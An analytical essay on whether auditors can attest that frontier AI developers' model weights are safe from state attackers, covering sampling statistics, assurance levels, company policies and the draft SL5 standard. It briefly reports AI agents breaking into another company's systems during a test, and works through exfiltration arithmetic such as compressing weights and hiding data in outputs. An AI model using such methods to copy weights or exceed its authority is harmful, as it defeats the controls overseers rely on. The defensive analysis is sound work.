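If an auditor tests 25 items and finds no failures, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that staff fail to carry out the control no more than about 11 percent of the time. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing 25 good items in a row would be less than 5 percent. A clean sample of 59 items lowers the bound to 5 percent, and a clean sample of 299 lowers it to 1 percent.

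The formula assumes that the auditor chooses items at random from a very large number, that the deviation rate doesn't change during the period, and that the auditor recognizes every deviation. If managers choose the items, 25 without deviations show very little. If the control happens only four times a year, the auditor can check all four occasions and doesn't need to estimate the rate. Software can sometimes check every item even when there are thousands, which also makes sampling unnecessary. An auditor may also have other evidence, such as interviews or a well-tested automatic setting, that justifies more confidence than the sample alone.

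The 11 percent is an upper bound, and the true rate may well be zero. But even a very low rate can be enough for an attacker. Suppose a developer has failed to patch one of its 1,000 servers. Its deviation rate is 0.1 percent, which most auditors would consider excellent. A random sample of 25 servers has a 2.5 percent chance of including the unpatched one. An attacker who can scan all 1,000 will find it, and may need only that one.

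In bookkeeping, the damage usually grows with the error rate. If a company makes mistakes on one invoice in a thousand, and the invoices are of similar size, its accounts are still mostly right. But an attacker could steal all of a developer's model weights through one forgotten server, if the weights can be reached from it.

The sample also shows only whether staff carried out the control, and a state may know an attack that the control would not stop.

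### Illustration: twenty routes to the weights

Suppose that someone interprets "high but not absolute" as 95 percent. A developer has twenty possible routes to its weights, and each one has a 95 percent chance of being blocked, independently of the others. (Twenty is not an extravagant number beside RAND's 38 attack vectors, although many of those are not complete routes.)

The chance that all twenty are blocked is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one is open is about 64 percent.

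If a random error, such as an employee's mistake, exposed one of these routes to a stranger who tried it once and left, the stranger would have a 5 percent chance of getting in. An attacker who can try every route succeeds if any of them is open, and so has a 64 percent chance against the same defenses. Preparation can raise that chance further. A state might buy the same firewall and practice on it, or wait for a week when the security team is moving offices.

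The result depends heavily on whether the routes are independent. If the same mistake would open all of them, and otherwise they would all stay closed, the chance of finding an open one falls to 5 percent. Real routes are probably only partly independent, since the same staff and software guard several of them.

The answer also depends on what the 95 percent refers to. An opinion like METR's is about whether the controls as a whole would achieve the commitments. If an auditor could establish that the controls together had a 95 percent chance of keeping a particular attacker out, there would be no need to multiply the chances for each route. But each of the twenty routes would then have to be blocked about 99.7 percent of the time, and showing that would take far more evidence than showing 95 percent.

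Adding layers of defense helps more than most other changes. Suppose every route has two independent barriers, each with a 5 percent chance of being open. An attacker needs both to be open, which happens 0.25 percent of the time on a given route. The chance of success across all twenty routes then falls from 64 percent to about 5 percent. This is a good argument for the redundancy in RAND's security levels, but it fails if one stolen administrator's password opens both barriers.

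Detection also helps. If each failed attempt has a 10 percent chance of alerting the developer, and an alert ends the operation, an attacker who tries the routes one at a time has about a 33 percent chance of success. If the chance of an alert is 50 percent, the chance of success falls to about 10 percent. Even after an alert, though, a state may try again the following year with a different method.

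Like an attacker, an auditor could start with the harm and work backward. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes auditors who map the ways a risk could materialize and then examine the controls along each path. Its sample risk register rates theft of weights by a state actor as high as any other risk. The paper works through the paths for a different risk, the misuse of a model for cyberattacks, but the method would suit weight theft just as well. These internal auditors would report to the developer's board, and they could start from weight theft without waiting for management to make customers a promise about it.

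### Illustration: how much a clean opinion should change a reader's mind

In a clean opinion, the auditor reports no material problem. A qualified opinion includes an exception, such as a control that did not work. Readers need to compare how often well-protected and less well-protected companies receive each opinion to judge how useful it is as evidence of security against state attackers.

Suppose every developer is at either SL2 or SL4 on RAND's scale, and a reader initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a particular developer is at SL4. Suppose also that 98 percent of SL4 developers and 90 percent of SL2 developers get clean opinions, and the rest get qualified ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief after seeing evidence, is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary developers.

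| | Developers | Clean opinion | Qualified opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL4 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| SL2 | 950 | 855 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 904 | 96 |
| Share at SL4 | 5% | 5.4% | 1.0% |

A clean opinion raises the estimated probability that a company is at SL4 from 5 percent to only about 5.4 percent, because nearly every company gets one. A qualified opinion is stronger evidence and lowers the estimate from 5 percent to about 1 percent, but the company was already unlikely to be at SL4.

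These results depend on the pass rates at SL2 and SL4. If only 10 percent of SL2 developers could get a clean opinion, a clean opinion would raise the reader's belief that a developer is at SL4 from 5 percent to about 34 percent. The examination would have to be much harder to pass for this to happen, perhaps because it included break-in attempts by a strong team. SL4 developers could also pass less often than SL2 developers, because ambitious controls give a developer more ways to fail. If only 85 percent of SL4 developers got clean opinions, compared with 90 percent of SL2 developers, a clean opinion would slightly lower the chance that a developer was at SL4.

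With the original pass rates, ten clean opinions in a row would raise the 5 percent to only about 11 percent if the opinions were independent. They would not be, because the same auditor would probably examine much the same controls every year.

The example also leaves out careless companies, which is unfair to SOC 2. Suppose half of a group of software suppliers are careful, and 90 percent of the careful suppliers and 40 percent of the careless ones get clean opinions. A clean opinion then raises the chance that a supplier is careful from 50 to 69 percent. This is useful to a customer choosing between suppliers, but not to someone who already assumes that a developer is careful.

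All of this applies only to the auditor's opinion. In the full report, a single control that is rare at SL2 but common at SL4 should change the reader's mind far more than the favorable opinion does.

### AI Assurance Levels

Accountants have only two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) proposes four for audits of AI developers, called AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). The proposal covers several kinds of risk, including model theft. At higher levels, auditors have more access, spend more time and accept fewer claims without checking them.

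| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and a limited amount of internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inner workings of systems, plus logs, safety documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
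| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on hardware, and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

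Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, AAL-1 was already possible, and they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

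The levels differ largely in how far auditors trust the company. At AAL-1, they take its statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the areas they sample are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they would catch most concealment. At AAL-4, they would assume that the company might have a lot of money and a strong motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare this with verifying arms control treaties, where each side has to consider that the other may be lying.

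The AALs measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, not how strong an attacker the developer could stop. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. An AAL-4 audit might establish almost beyond doubt that a developer's weights are safe only from amateurs (OC1), while a developer whose defenses would stop most OC4 operations might have had only a brief AAL-1 audit. To understand a claim such as "this developer can keep out OC4 attackers", a reader needs RAND's scale for the attacker's capability and something like the AALs for how much confidence to place in the claim.

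The two overlap in places. An auditor who checks hardware for tampering by the developer might also find a chip that a foreign state has tampered with. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers for information about theft or unaccounted-for computing power. And if a company lies about its security, an auditor who can detect the lie is much more useful. But a developer could be completely honest with its auditors and not know that a state was already inside its network.

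More thorough audits can also create new ways to steal the weights. At AAL-4, several teams of auditors would be able to inspect the weights, and a state could try to bribe, trick or infiltrate each one. Brundage and colleagues recognize this danger and propose that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, or use secure computing environments that let them run tests without taking anything away. OpenMined, which makes software for such environments, has tried them with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production.

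## What AI developers promise about state attackers, and whether an auditor could attest to it

A SOC 2 auditor judges controls against management's promises, so an opinion on a frontier developer's security can cover state attackers only if the developer has promised something about them. Anthropic has published the most about which attackers it considers. OpenAI describes its controls in more detail than it describes the attackers they should stop. Google DeepMind set its current security standard for misuse risks with criminals and insiders in mind.

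### Anthropic

Anthropic used to tie its safeguards to AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its baseline, ASL-2, included defenses against opportunistic attempts to steal weights. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the next level, ASL-3, for its model Claude Opus 4, and described the required protection as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". It had not established that the model needed ASL-3, but explained in its report on the activation that it was acting as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

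Under the policy then in force, Anthropic would test whether it was "highly protected against non-state attackers". The attackers in scope included hacktivists, organized criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies. State programs counted only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic meant to withstand a foreign agency that sent the same malicious email to a thousand companies, but the ASL-3 standard did not cover a new chain of attacks developed for Anthropic in particular. The standard is roughly OC3 on RAND's scale.

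The policy also excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and eight days before the activation, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Anthropic still promised controls against basic insider risk, meaning risk from employees without access to the systems that process the weights. The policy therefore seems not to have covered a researcher who worked with the weights and decided to sell them, even if no state was involved.

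Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 8) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3. Its recommendations go further for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, or that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic thinks developers of such models would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". For automated research, it also wants a strong argument that even teams backed by top-tier states could not use stolen weights to greatly increase their chances of causing a catastrophe.

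Anthropic's policy mentions "SL4" only in the column of recommendations, which the company says it cannot commit to following on its own. In the column for its own commitments, Anthropic promises, for automated research, to complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. That is much easier to keep than a promise to stop those attackers.

Anthropic has also made commitments meant to keep it in line with the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A further commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it will require a strong argument along the lines of the recommendations and delay development as needed.

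When Anthropic (2026) announced this new structure in February, it cited RAND's judgment that the highest security level was "currently not possible". RAND wrote that about SL5, but Anthropic recommends the level below it.

Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review of its compliance with the policy about once a year. The review will cover the main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm, for example, that Anthropic published its risk reports on time and kept a channel for staff complaints. The review will not cover whether a state could copy the weights, because that is a substantive outcome.

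### OpenAI

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its measures for unreleased weights include encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs, and approval by more than one person. OpenAI also screens its staff and watches for unusual activity inside the company. The framework identifies no potential weight thieves other than insiders, and it does not specify how capable an outside attacker the controls should stop. The framework is a public summary of a longer document required in the EU, so OpenAI may have been more specific in private.

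In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI responded with stronger encryption and protection for weights, isolated testing environments and tighter network access. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

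Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described network controls meant to stop an attacker who takes over one workload or supporting service from reaching the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI introduced many of these controls after its own AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The controls would also hinder human thieves, because they make it harder to move terabytes of weights out of the network.

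In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and listed two routes to severe harm that its safeguards had to cover: malicious people using the model, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorized. Weight theft is not on the list, although the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports encryption and enhanced access controls for Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training.

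Stealing the weights would undo much of the protection against misuse, including OpenAI's plan to initially limit Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. A state that wants those capabilities therefore gains more from theft as OpenAI gets better at preventing misuse through its own service.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), had already asked OpenAI to discuss which attackers it planned to withstand and which it didn't, as Anthropic had done. It also suggested publishing statements that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. In its August and September posts about Astra, OpenAI announced new controls but did not specify which attackers the controls were meant to stop.

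OpenAI says that SOC 2 Type II evaluations support a security program that protects model weights, training data and customer data, but it does not specify in that statement which systems the auditors examined. Anthropic and Google also offer SOC 2 reports to business customers, and Google's cover its cloud services. Recipients should first check whether the system description in the report includes where the developer trains and stores its models. An auditor could examine a chatbot service thoroughly without looking at the research cluster where the weights are created.

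### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on April 17, 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company raised its security bar for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

These additions cover roughly the attackers in RAND's OC3 grade, so the new standard may be closer to SL3 than its name suggests. It is still meant to stop gangs and employees, not intelligence agencies. The commentary welcomes the stricter standard but criticizes the framework for relying on Google DeepMind's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

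### The European code and the Illinois law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must set a security goal specifying which attackers its measures should stop. The goal has to include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The chapter doesn't list state attackers, so the goal has to cover them only if the developer expects them.

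A draft of the code seems to have been more specific. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is an example of what a developer might write to follow the code. An early version, based on a draft of the code, included security measures that met "at least RAND SL3 security goals". METR later revised it to follow the final text. Even SL3 would not have covered a state's ordinary operations. The final wording is more open, and it could lead to a stronger goal if the developer is candid about which attackers it expects. A company whose model can find unknown flaws in hardened systems would have trouble arguing that it doesn't expect states to be interested.

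Unlike the company policies, Illinois SB 315 makes an audit compulsory. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that similar laws in California and New York do not require one. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor's pay can't depend on the result, and the developer must provide unredacted material where the auditor reasonably needs it, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* by the law firm McDermott.

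The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". Neither law firm mentions a required level of assurance, such as reasonable or limited. Developers must address cybersecurity in a published framework, according to the bill summary on the tracking site LegiScan, *IL SB0315* (2026), but the summary does not specify which attackers the framework must address. A developer whose framework excluded state attackers could apparently comply in full and still be vulnerable to them.

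### Putting an OC4 promise to the test

A developer that promised its customers that "weights are protected against OC4 attackers" would be going further than any of these companies. It would be claiming to withstand a team of 100 professionals with a year, up to $10 million, and a government's power to intercept communications.

Under the attestation standards, an accountant can accept an engagement only if the criteria for judging the subject are suitable, meaning relevant, objective, measurable and complete. In a SOC 2 examination, these requirements apply to the trust services criteria, which the AICPA already considers suitable. But the auditor would have to judge the controls against the developer's promise, so the promise would need to be clear enough for that. The developer could also commission a separate examination of the claim itself. The definition of an OC4 attacker would then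 be one of the criteria, and would itself have to meet the four requirements.

The promise is relevant because a worried government official wants to know about the attacker's strength. It would still leave some of the official's questions open, since a state that made the theft a top priority would be an OC5 attacker.

Objective criteria are free from bias. The definition of OC4 is unlikely to be biased toward developers, because RAND wrote it and does not sell AI models. The word "protected" is more open to bias. RAND expects that an SL4 system would likely stop most OC4 operations, but a customer might take "protected" to mean that it stops nearly all of them. If management is allowed to choose the meaning after seeing how well its system performs, the criterion is biased in management's favor.

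Measurability is the hardest test. Criteria are measurable if competent people who apply them to the same facts would reach reasonably consistent conclusions. RAND's experts disagreed most about the two state grades. Anthropic's industry recommendations raise the same difficulty, because they call for a "strong argument" that theft will not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It also says that the security needed depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. An accounting firm would find that standard hard to apply, because it would have to decide whether such a regime was credible and which attackers it bound.

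The auditor could measure protection more concretely by staging attacks. Suppose the developer defines "protected" as stopping more than half of OC4 operations, which is close to RAND's wording. If half of all operations succeeded, the chance that five independent test operations would all fail is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. Five is therefore the fewest failed attacks that would support the claim with 95 percent confidence. At RAND's full budget for each operation, five attacks would cost $50 million and take 500 person-years. If "protected" meant stopping more than 95 percent of operations, the auditor would need 59 failed attacks, which would cost $590 million.

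Even these figures make the test look better than it would be. A budget of $10 million for 100 people is $100,000 each, and experienced hackers would probably charge a private company far more. The testers also couldn't lawfully do some things that a foreign state could, such as blackmail an engineer or secretly tamper with another company's chips. If one attack revealed a weakness, the developer would fix it, so the remaining attacks would be on a different system.

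To meet the completeness test, the developer would have to expand its short promise to say which weights it covers, over what period, and what counts as success for the attacker. "Weights" could mean only the copies that serve customers, or it could include backups, checkpoints and copies held by a cloud provider. If each operation had a 10 percent chance of success, and a state tried five independent ones in a year, its overall chance would be about 41 percent. A developer could honestly call that system protected against an OC4 operation, but the description would mislead a reader interested in the whole year. If the auditor excluded the cloud provider's buildings and hardware, as METR's auditor did, the opinion would not cover several attack methods used mainly by states.

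Short of 59 staged attacks, an auditor would have to build the case from several kinds of evidence:

- an inventory of every copy of the weights, which someone other than the developer's own staff has checked
- an analysis of each route to those copies, showing what an OC4 team could do and which barriers would stop it
- attacks by a strong outside team, with some of the testers starting from an employee's level of access
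- examinations of the cloud provider and the main hardware suppliers
- a search for intruders who are already inside

Each item on this list is obtainable, and a developer that had all of them would deserve to be taken seriously. The auditor would still have to generalize from this evidence to all OC4 attackers, and another auditor might reasonably decline to do so. A year without a known theft would add little evidence, because a developer is less likely to notice more capable spies.

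### Who could judge the evidence

The attestation standards also require competence. Under the older standard, PCAOB AT Section 101, accountants may rely on specialists for part of the knowledge they need, but only if they can explain the task to the specialists and evaluate their work. An accountant therefore doesn't need to know how to exploit a browser, but someone on the engagement must be able to tell whether the testers were as capable as an OC4 team.

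Many of the people best able to judge defenses against state attackers have worked for intelligence agencies. They may know of relevant attacks that they can't describe to colleagues who lack a security clearance, or in a report for customers. An accountant could therefore be unable to check the reasoning behind a specialist's conclusion. Hiring cleared staff would help, and having a government agency assess the testers might too, but an ordinary SOC 2 engagement includes neither.

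Developers and lawmakers have so far chosen reviewers mainly to answer questions other than whether model weights are safe from state attackers. For outside reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic wants people with experience testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company, but it does not ask for experience of espionage. It sends reviewers the report, may answer follow-up questions, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Good reviewers might find weak reasoning about security in that time, but they would not be attacking the weight store. Davis Wright Tremaine says the Illinois law contains detailed requirements for auditors' competence. These would have to suit audits of a whole safety framework, which may cover protecting weights from states only briefly or not at all.

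### Two-person approval for every export

A developer might promise only that two authorized people must approve every export of weights. OpenAI's access controls similarly include approval by several people.

An auditor could test this promise with familiar methods. A specialist could examine the approval software, attempt an export with only one approval, and confirm that the system blocks it. The auditor could then check that every export in the year's log had two approvals from different people. Two competent auditors would probably reach the same conclusion, so the criterion is measurable. It is also clearly relevant to state attackers, because needing a colleague's approval makes a planted spy's job harder.

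The auditor could still have trouble verifying the word "every". Suppose the log contains 300 exports, all properly approved, while separate network records show 302 transfers large enough to contain the weights. The extra two might be harmless backups or a theft. Sampling the log would not reveal them, because they aren't in it. The auditor would have to look for other ways the weights could leave the store, and the developer would have to define "export" precisely enough to settle whether a backup counts.

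The auditor can see that two people approved an export, but not whether they gave it any thought. With 300 exports a year, the approvers handle more than one per working day, and some may click "approve" out of habit.

Even if the developer keeps this promise, a state could recruit two employees, take over the accounts of both approvers, or attack the server directly without requesting an export. The promise is narrow enough for an auditor to attest to because it leaves out these attacks. It may be complete enough for readers concerned about lone insiders, but not for those concerned about states.

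Other promises fall between these two.

| Promise | What the auditor would check | How a state could steal the weights without the developer breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Every measure on RAND's SL4 list is in place | Whether each measure exists and works | By a method that the list doesn't stop |
| No single compromised machine can reach the internet | What specialists can reach after taking over one machine at a time | By compromising two machines |
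| An outside team with a stated budget and rules failed to copy the weights | Who the testers were, what they tried and how they reported it | By a method that the rules excluded |
| Two people approve every export | Software settings, logs and other routes out | By avoiding the export system |

The promise about compromised machines is adapted from the network controls that OpenAI announced in August. It is attractive because it limits attackers of every grade without requiring the auditor to estimate their skill. Readers would learn the most about real attacks from the promise about an outside team, provided that the team's size, budget and rules are published with the result. A well-informed reader would learn far more from all four promises than from a bare claim about OC4 attackers, and an auditor could examine each promise.

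### Who decides what to promise

These examples make a good case for the trust services criteria. A developer that wanted an accountant to examine its security against state attackers would not have to wait for the AICPA to write a new standard. It could promise that level of security, and the auditor would have to judge the controls against the promise. Seven ordinary measures would no longer be enough under CC6.6, the criterion on outside threats, and a risk assessment that ignored foreign intelligence services would be hard to defend. If the controls fell short, the auditor could qualify the opinion.

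Because management writes the promise, it can also strengthen it quickly. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one night and announced stricter security controls the next day, which is faster than few legislatures could act. A government that ordered developers to stop OC4 attackers would face the same measurement problems unless it also specified how to test their defenses.

But management can also decline to make the promise, or change it later. Anthropic removed more insiders from the scope of ASL-3 without having to weaken any controls. A SOC 2 auditor judging the company against that standard would then have had fewer possible failures to report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes a larger change. Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the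 next level. In 2026, it replaced this approach, arguing that a developer that paused alone might only let less careful competitors take the lead.

Anthropic's reasoning may be right, but it gives every developer a reason not to promise security against state attackers before its rivals do. SOC 2 adds to this incentive, because a clean opinion is cheaper and safer to get when a developer makes only ordinary promises. Anthropic concludes that the best way to put its industry recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

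In its study of compliance regimes, RAND outlines four ways to organize AI security. A government could enforce standards on developers of high-risk models, or it could authorize developers to sell to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify its members, or developers could regulate themselves with more help from the government. Only enforced standards would bind a developer that did not sell to the government, did not join a consortium and left state attackers out of its own commitments.

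## The draft Security Level 5 standard

RAND described Security Level 5 in 2024 as a goal with a benchmark list of measures. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of engineers and security strategists, is turning that goal into a standard that a company could build to. The first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March as a preliminary draft. Unlike SOC 2, it starts from a described attacker and specifies many of the controls, though it still leaves a surprising amount for the company to decide.

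### Who wrote it, and against whom

The task force started in March 2025 as a project inside a US nonprofit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The six people who signed the draft lead a group of about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators. A separate group of senior security executives advises them. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Thiergart and colleagues caution that being listed does not imply agreement with everything in the draft.

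The assumed attacker is RAND's OC5, about 1,000 people working for several years with up to $1 billion. The main target Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is an AI company close to automating its own research. They expect the value of such a company's best models to come increasingly from internal research and less from selling access to customers. This matters for the design because a model with no outside customers can run on a network with no outside connections.

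The task force wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. *Lisa Thiergart*, the Institute for Security and Technology's short biography of the lead author, gives the switching time as one to three months.

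A web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), is marked as updated on June 4. It is hosted outside the task force's own site, so its status is uncertain. It is still version 0.1, with 43 controls in ten families, the same number as in March. The wording is also unchanged for the bandwidth limit in the task force's *Prevent Exfiltration* and the unsolved problems in its *Open Questions*.

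### A catalog with blanks

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalog from which NIST builds its control baselines. NIST writes many of the controls with blanks, called organization-defined parameters. Control AU-6, for example, requires an organization to review its audit records for unusual activity at an "organization-defined frequency". The *Rev5 Control Guidance* from FedRAMP, the US government program that approves cloud services, reproduces the control with the blank. One company could write "daily" and another "once a year", and both would have a version of the same control. An authority above the organization can also fill in a blank, as FedRAMP does for some controls.

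An overlay adapts the catalog to a particular purpose. NIST's *CUI Overlay*, for instance, adapts it to sensitive but unclassified government information. Thiergart and colleagues copy NIST's text word for word, add guidance for SL5 and fill in some of the blanks. They chose this form because NIST's catalog is well tested, many organizations with high security needs already use it, and an overlay shows readers exactly what is new.

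In control SC-29, NIST tells organizations to use a diverse set of technologies but lets them choose which components this covers. Thiergart and colleagues fill in that blank with the devices that encrypt traffic between facilities, and they require at least two from different suppliers on every connection. This makes NIST's general advice specific enough for an inspector to check by looking at the installed devices.

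Existing standards leave room for such an overlay. The main finding of the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* is that the most commonly used security standards were not designed for AI training. In July 2026, NIST released a draft analysis of threats and security gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, with what it calls basic recommendations.

### The network, the enclaves and the rooms

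Under the draft, a company develops, trains and internally runs its most important models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network may include several data centers and a city office, joined by encrypted links.

Inside this network, the weights stay in weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the few activities that need direct access to the weights: training, fine-tuning and running the model, and studying its inner workings. Each enclave must fit within one facility and may not connect directly to another enclave. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, so an intruder who gets a program into an enclave still has to get it approved or bypass the check.

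Under the draft standard, encrypted traffic between facilities passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. If a foreign agency had tampered with one maker's devices, it would still have to break the other maker's encryption. The NSA recommends the same principle and calls it the Rule of Two. The protection is weaker if both makers buy the same flawed chip or use the same software library. The draft doesn't rule this out, because it defines different suppliers as different companies producing the devices.

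All the equipment, and every place where staff can use the network, must be inside areas the draft calls Red Zones. Two authorized people must be present there at all times. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort. These rules are meant to stop a spy who passes vetting from succeeding alone. Operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of whom has the highest clearance.

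The company runs its own version of US government security clearances. Candidates fill in a disclosure form modeled on the government's, and the company checks it against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. It rescreens staff at least every 18 months, or every 13 months at the top level. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against OC5 attackers and suggest that companies may need the government's help.

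The rooms follow US rules for facilities that hold highly classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, doors come in interlocking pairs so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague, and staff may not bring in wireless devices. Shielding protects against side-channel attacks by blocking electromagnetic signals that might reveal what the machines are doing. The racks that process the most important models need their own shielding of 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, which lets through at most one ten-billionth of a signal's power. The draft is stricter than the usual government rules in one respect, because even encrypted traffic from a weight enclave must run through hardened, alarmed conduits when it leaves a Red Zone.

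The draft requires some equipment that isn't available yet, including AI chips that can keep weights secret from the computer they are plugged into, even if an attacker controls that computer. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. A company that wants better chips in 2029 has to persuade a manufacturer before the design is fixed.

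### How long would a copy take?

An OC5 attacker might get past all of these barriers, so the draft requires hardware at the edge of each enclave that limits how much data can leave per second, whatever the software inside does. Thiergart and colleagues expect this limit to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt.

The time needed to copy a model is easy to calculate:

copying time = size of the weights ÷ outbound rate

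A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB), or 2 trillion bytes. If the hardware lets out 63 kilobytes (63,000 bytes) per second, sending out a full copy takes about a year (about 31.5 million seconds).

The thief can shorten the copying time by compressing the weights. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the copying time to three months, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse. If the company keeps the same model in four enclaves and the thief controls all of them, the thief can send a different quarter of the file out of each.

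| What the thief copies | Data leaving each enclave | Time at 63 kB per second |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at two bytes each | 2 TB | About a year |
| The same model at a quarter of the size | 0.5 TB | About three months |
| The compressed model, split among four enclaves | 0.125 TB | About 23 days |
| A model with ten billion parameters at two bytes each | 0.02 TB | Under four days |

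These figures are illustrative, because the draft sets no number for the limit. Companies are to choose one based on the size of their models and their own view of the threat, so that theft would be "infeasible within acceptable time scales". The draft also assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and requires other controls where this isn't true. This matters because the company would have to lower the rate a hundredfold to give the ten-billion-parameter model in the table the same protection as the large one.

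A year may not be long enough either. The attacker described in the draft can work for several years, so it would have time to finish a twelve-month copy if it went undetected. To make copying the compressed trillion-parameter model take three years, the company would have to lower the limit to about 5 kB per second. However, weights lose value as newer models appear, so a state might not want to spend a billion dollars on weights that will be three years old when the copy is complete.

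The thief also has to share the connection with legitimate work. If normal outputs use 90 percent of the permitted rate, a copy that would take one year at the full rate would take ten. The thief could copy the weights faster by replacing real outputs, which staff might notice, or by hiding pieces of the weights inside them. The draft therefore adds monitoring for hidden data and unusual traffic. The calculation above matters most if this monitoring fails.

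### How much useful work fits through the limit

A low limit is practical only if the company can work within it. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 63 kB per second is about 16,000 tokens per second for the whole enclave. If a company runs 10,000 AI agents on research, each producing 50 tokens per second, their combined output is about 2 MB per second. A limit high enough to let all of this out would also let out a full copy of the 2 TB model in less than 12 days, or a compressed copy in three.

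Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the traffic. The enclave can send out only the model's answer and hold back its thinking, the working text it produces before answering. If thinking made up 90 percent of the agents' output, the flow would fall to 200 kB per second, and a full copy would take nearly four months. The strongest model could also send out a short plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move into the enclave, where their traffic doesn't count toward the limit. Each of these changes has drawbacks. For example, researchers outside the enclave can't read thinking that is held back, and every extra system inside gives an intruder another place to hide.

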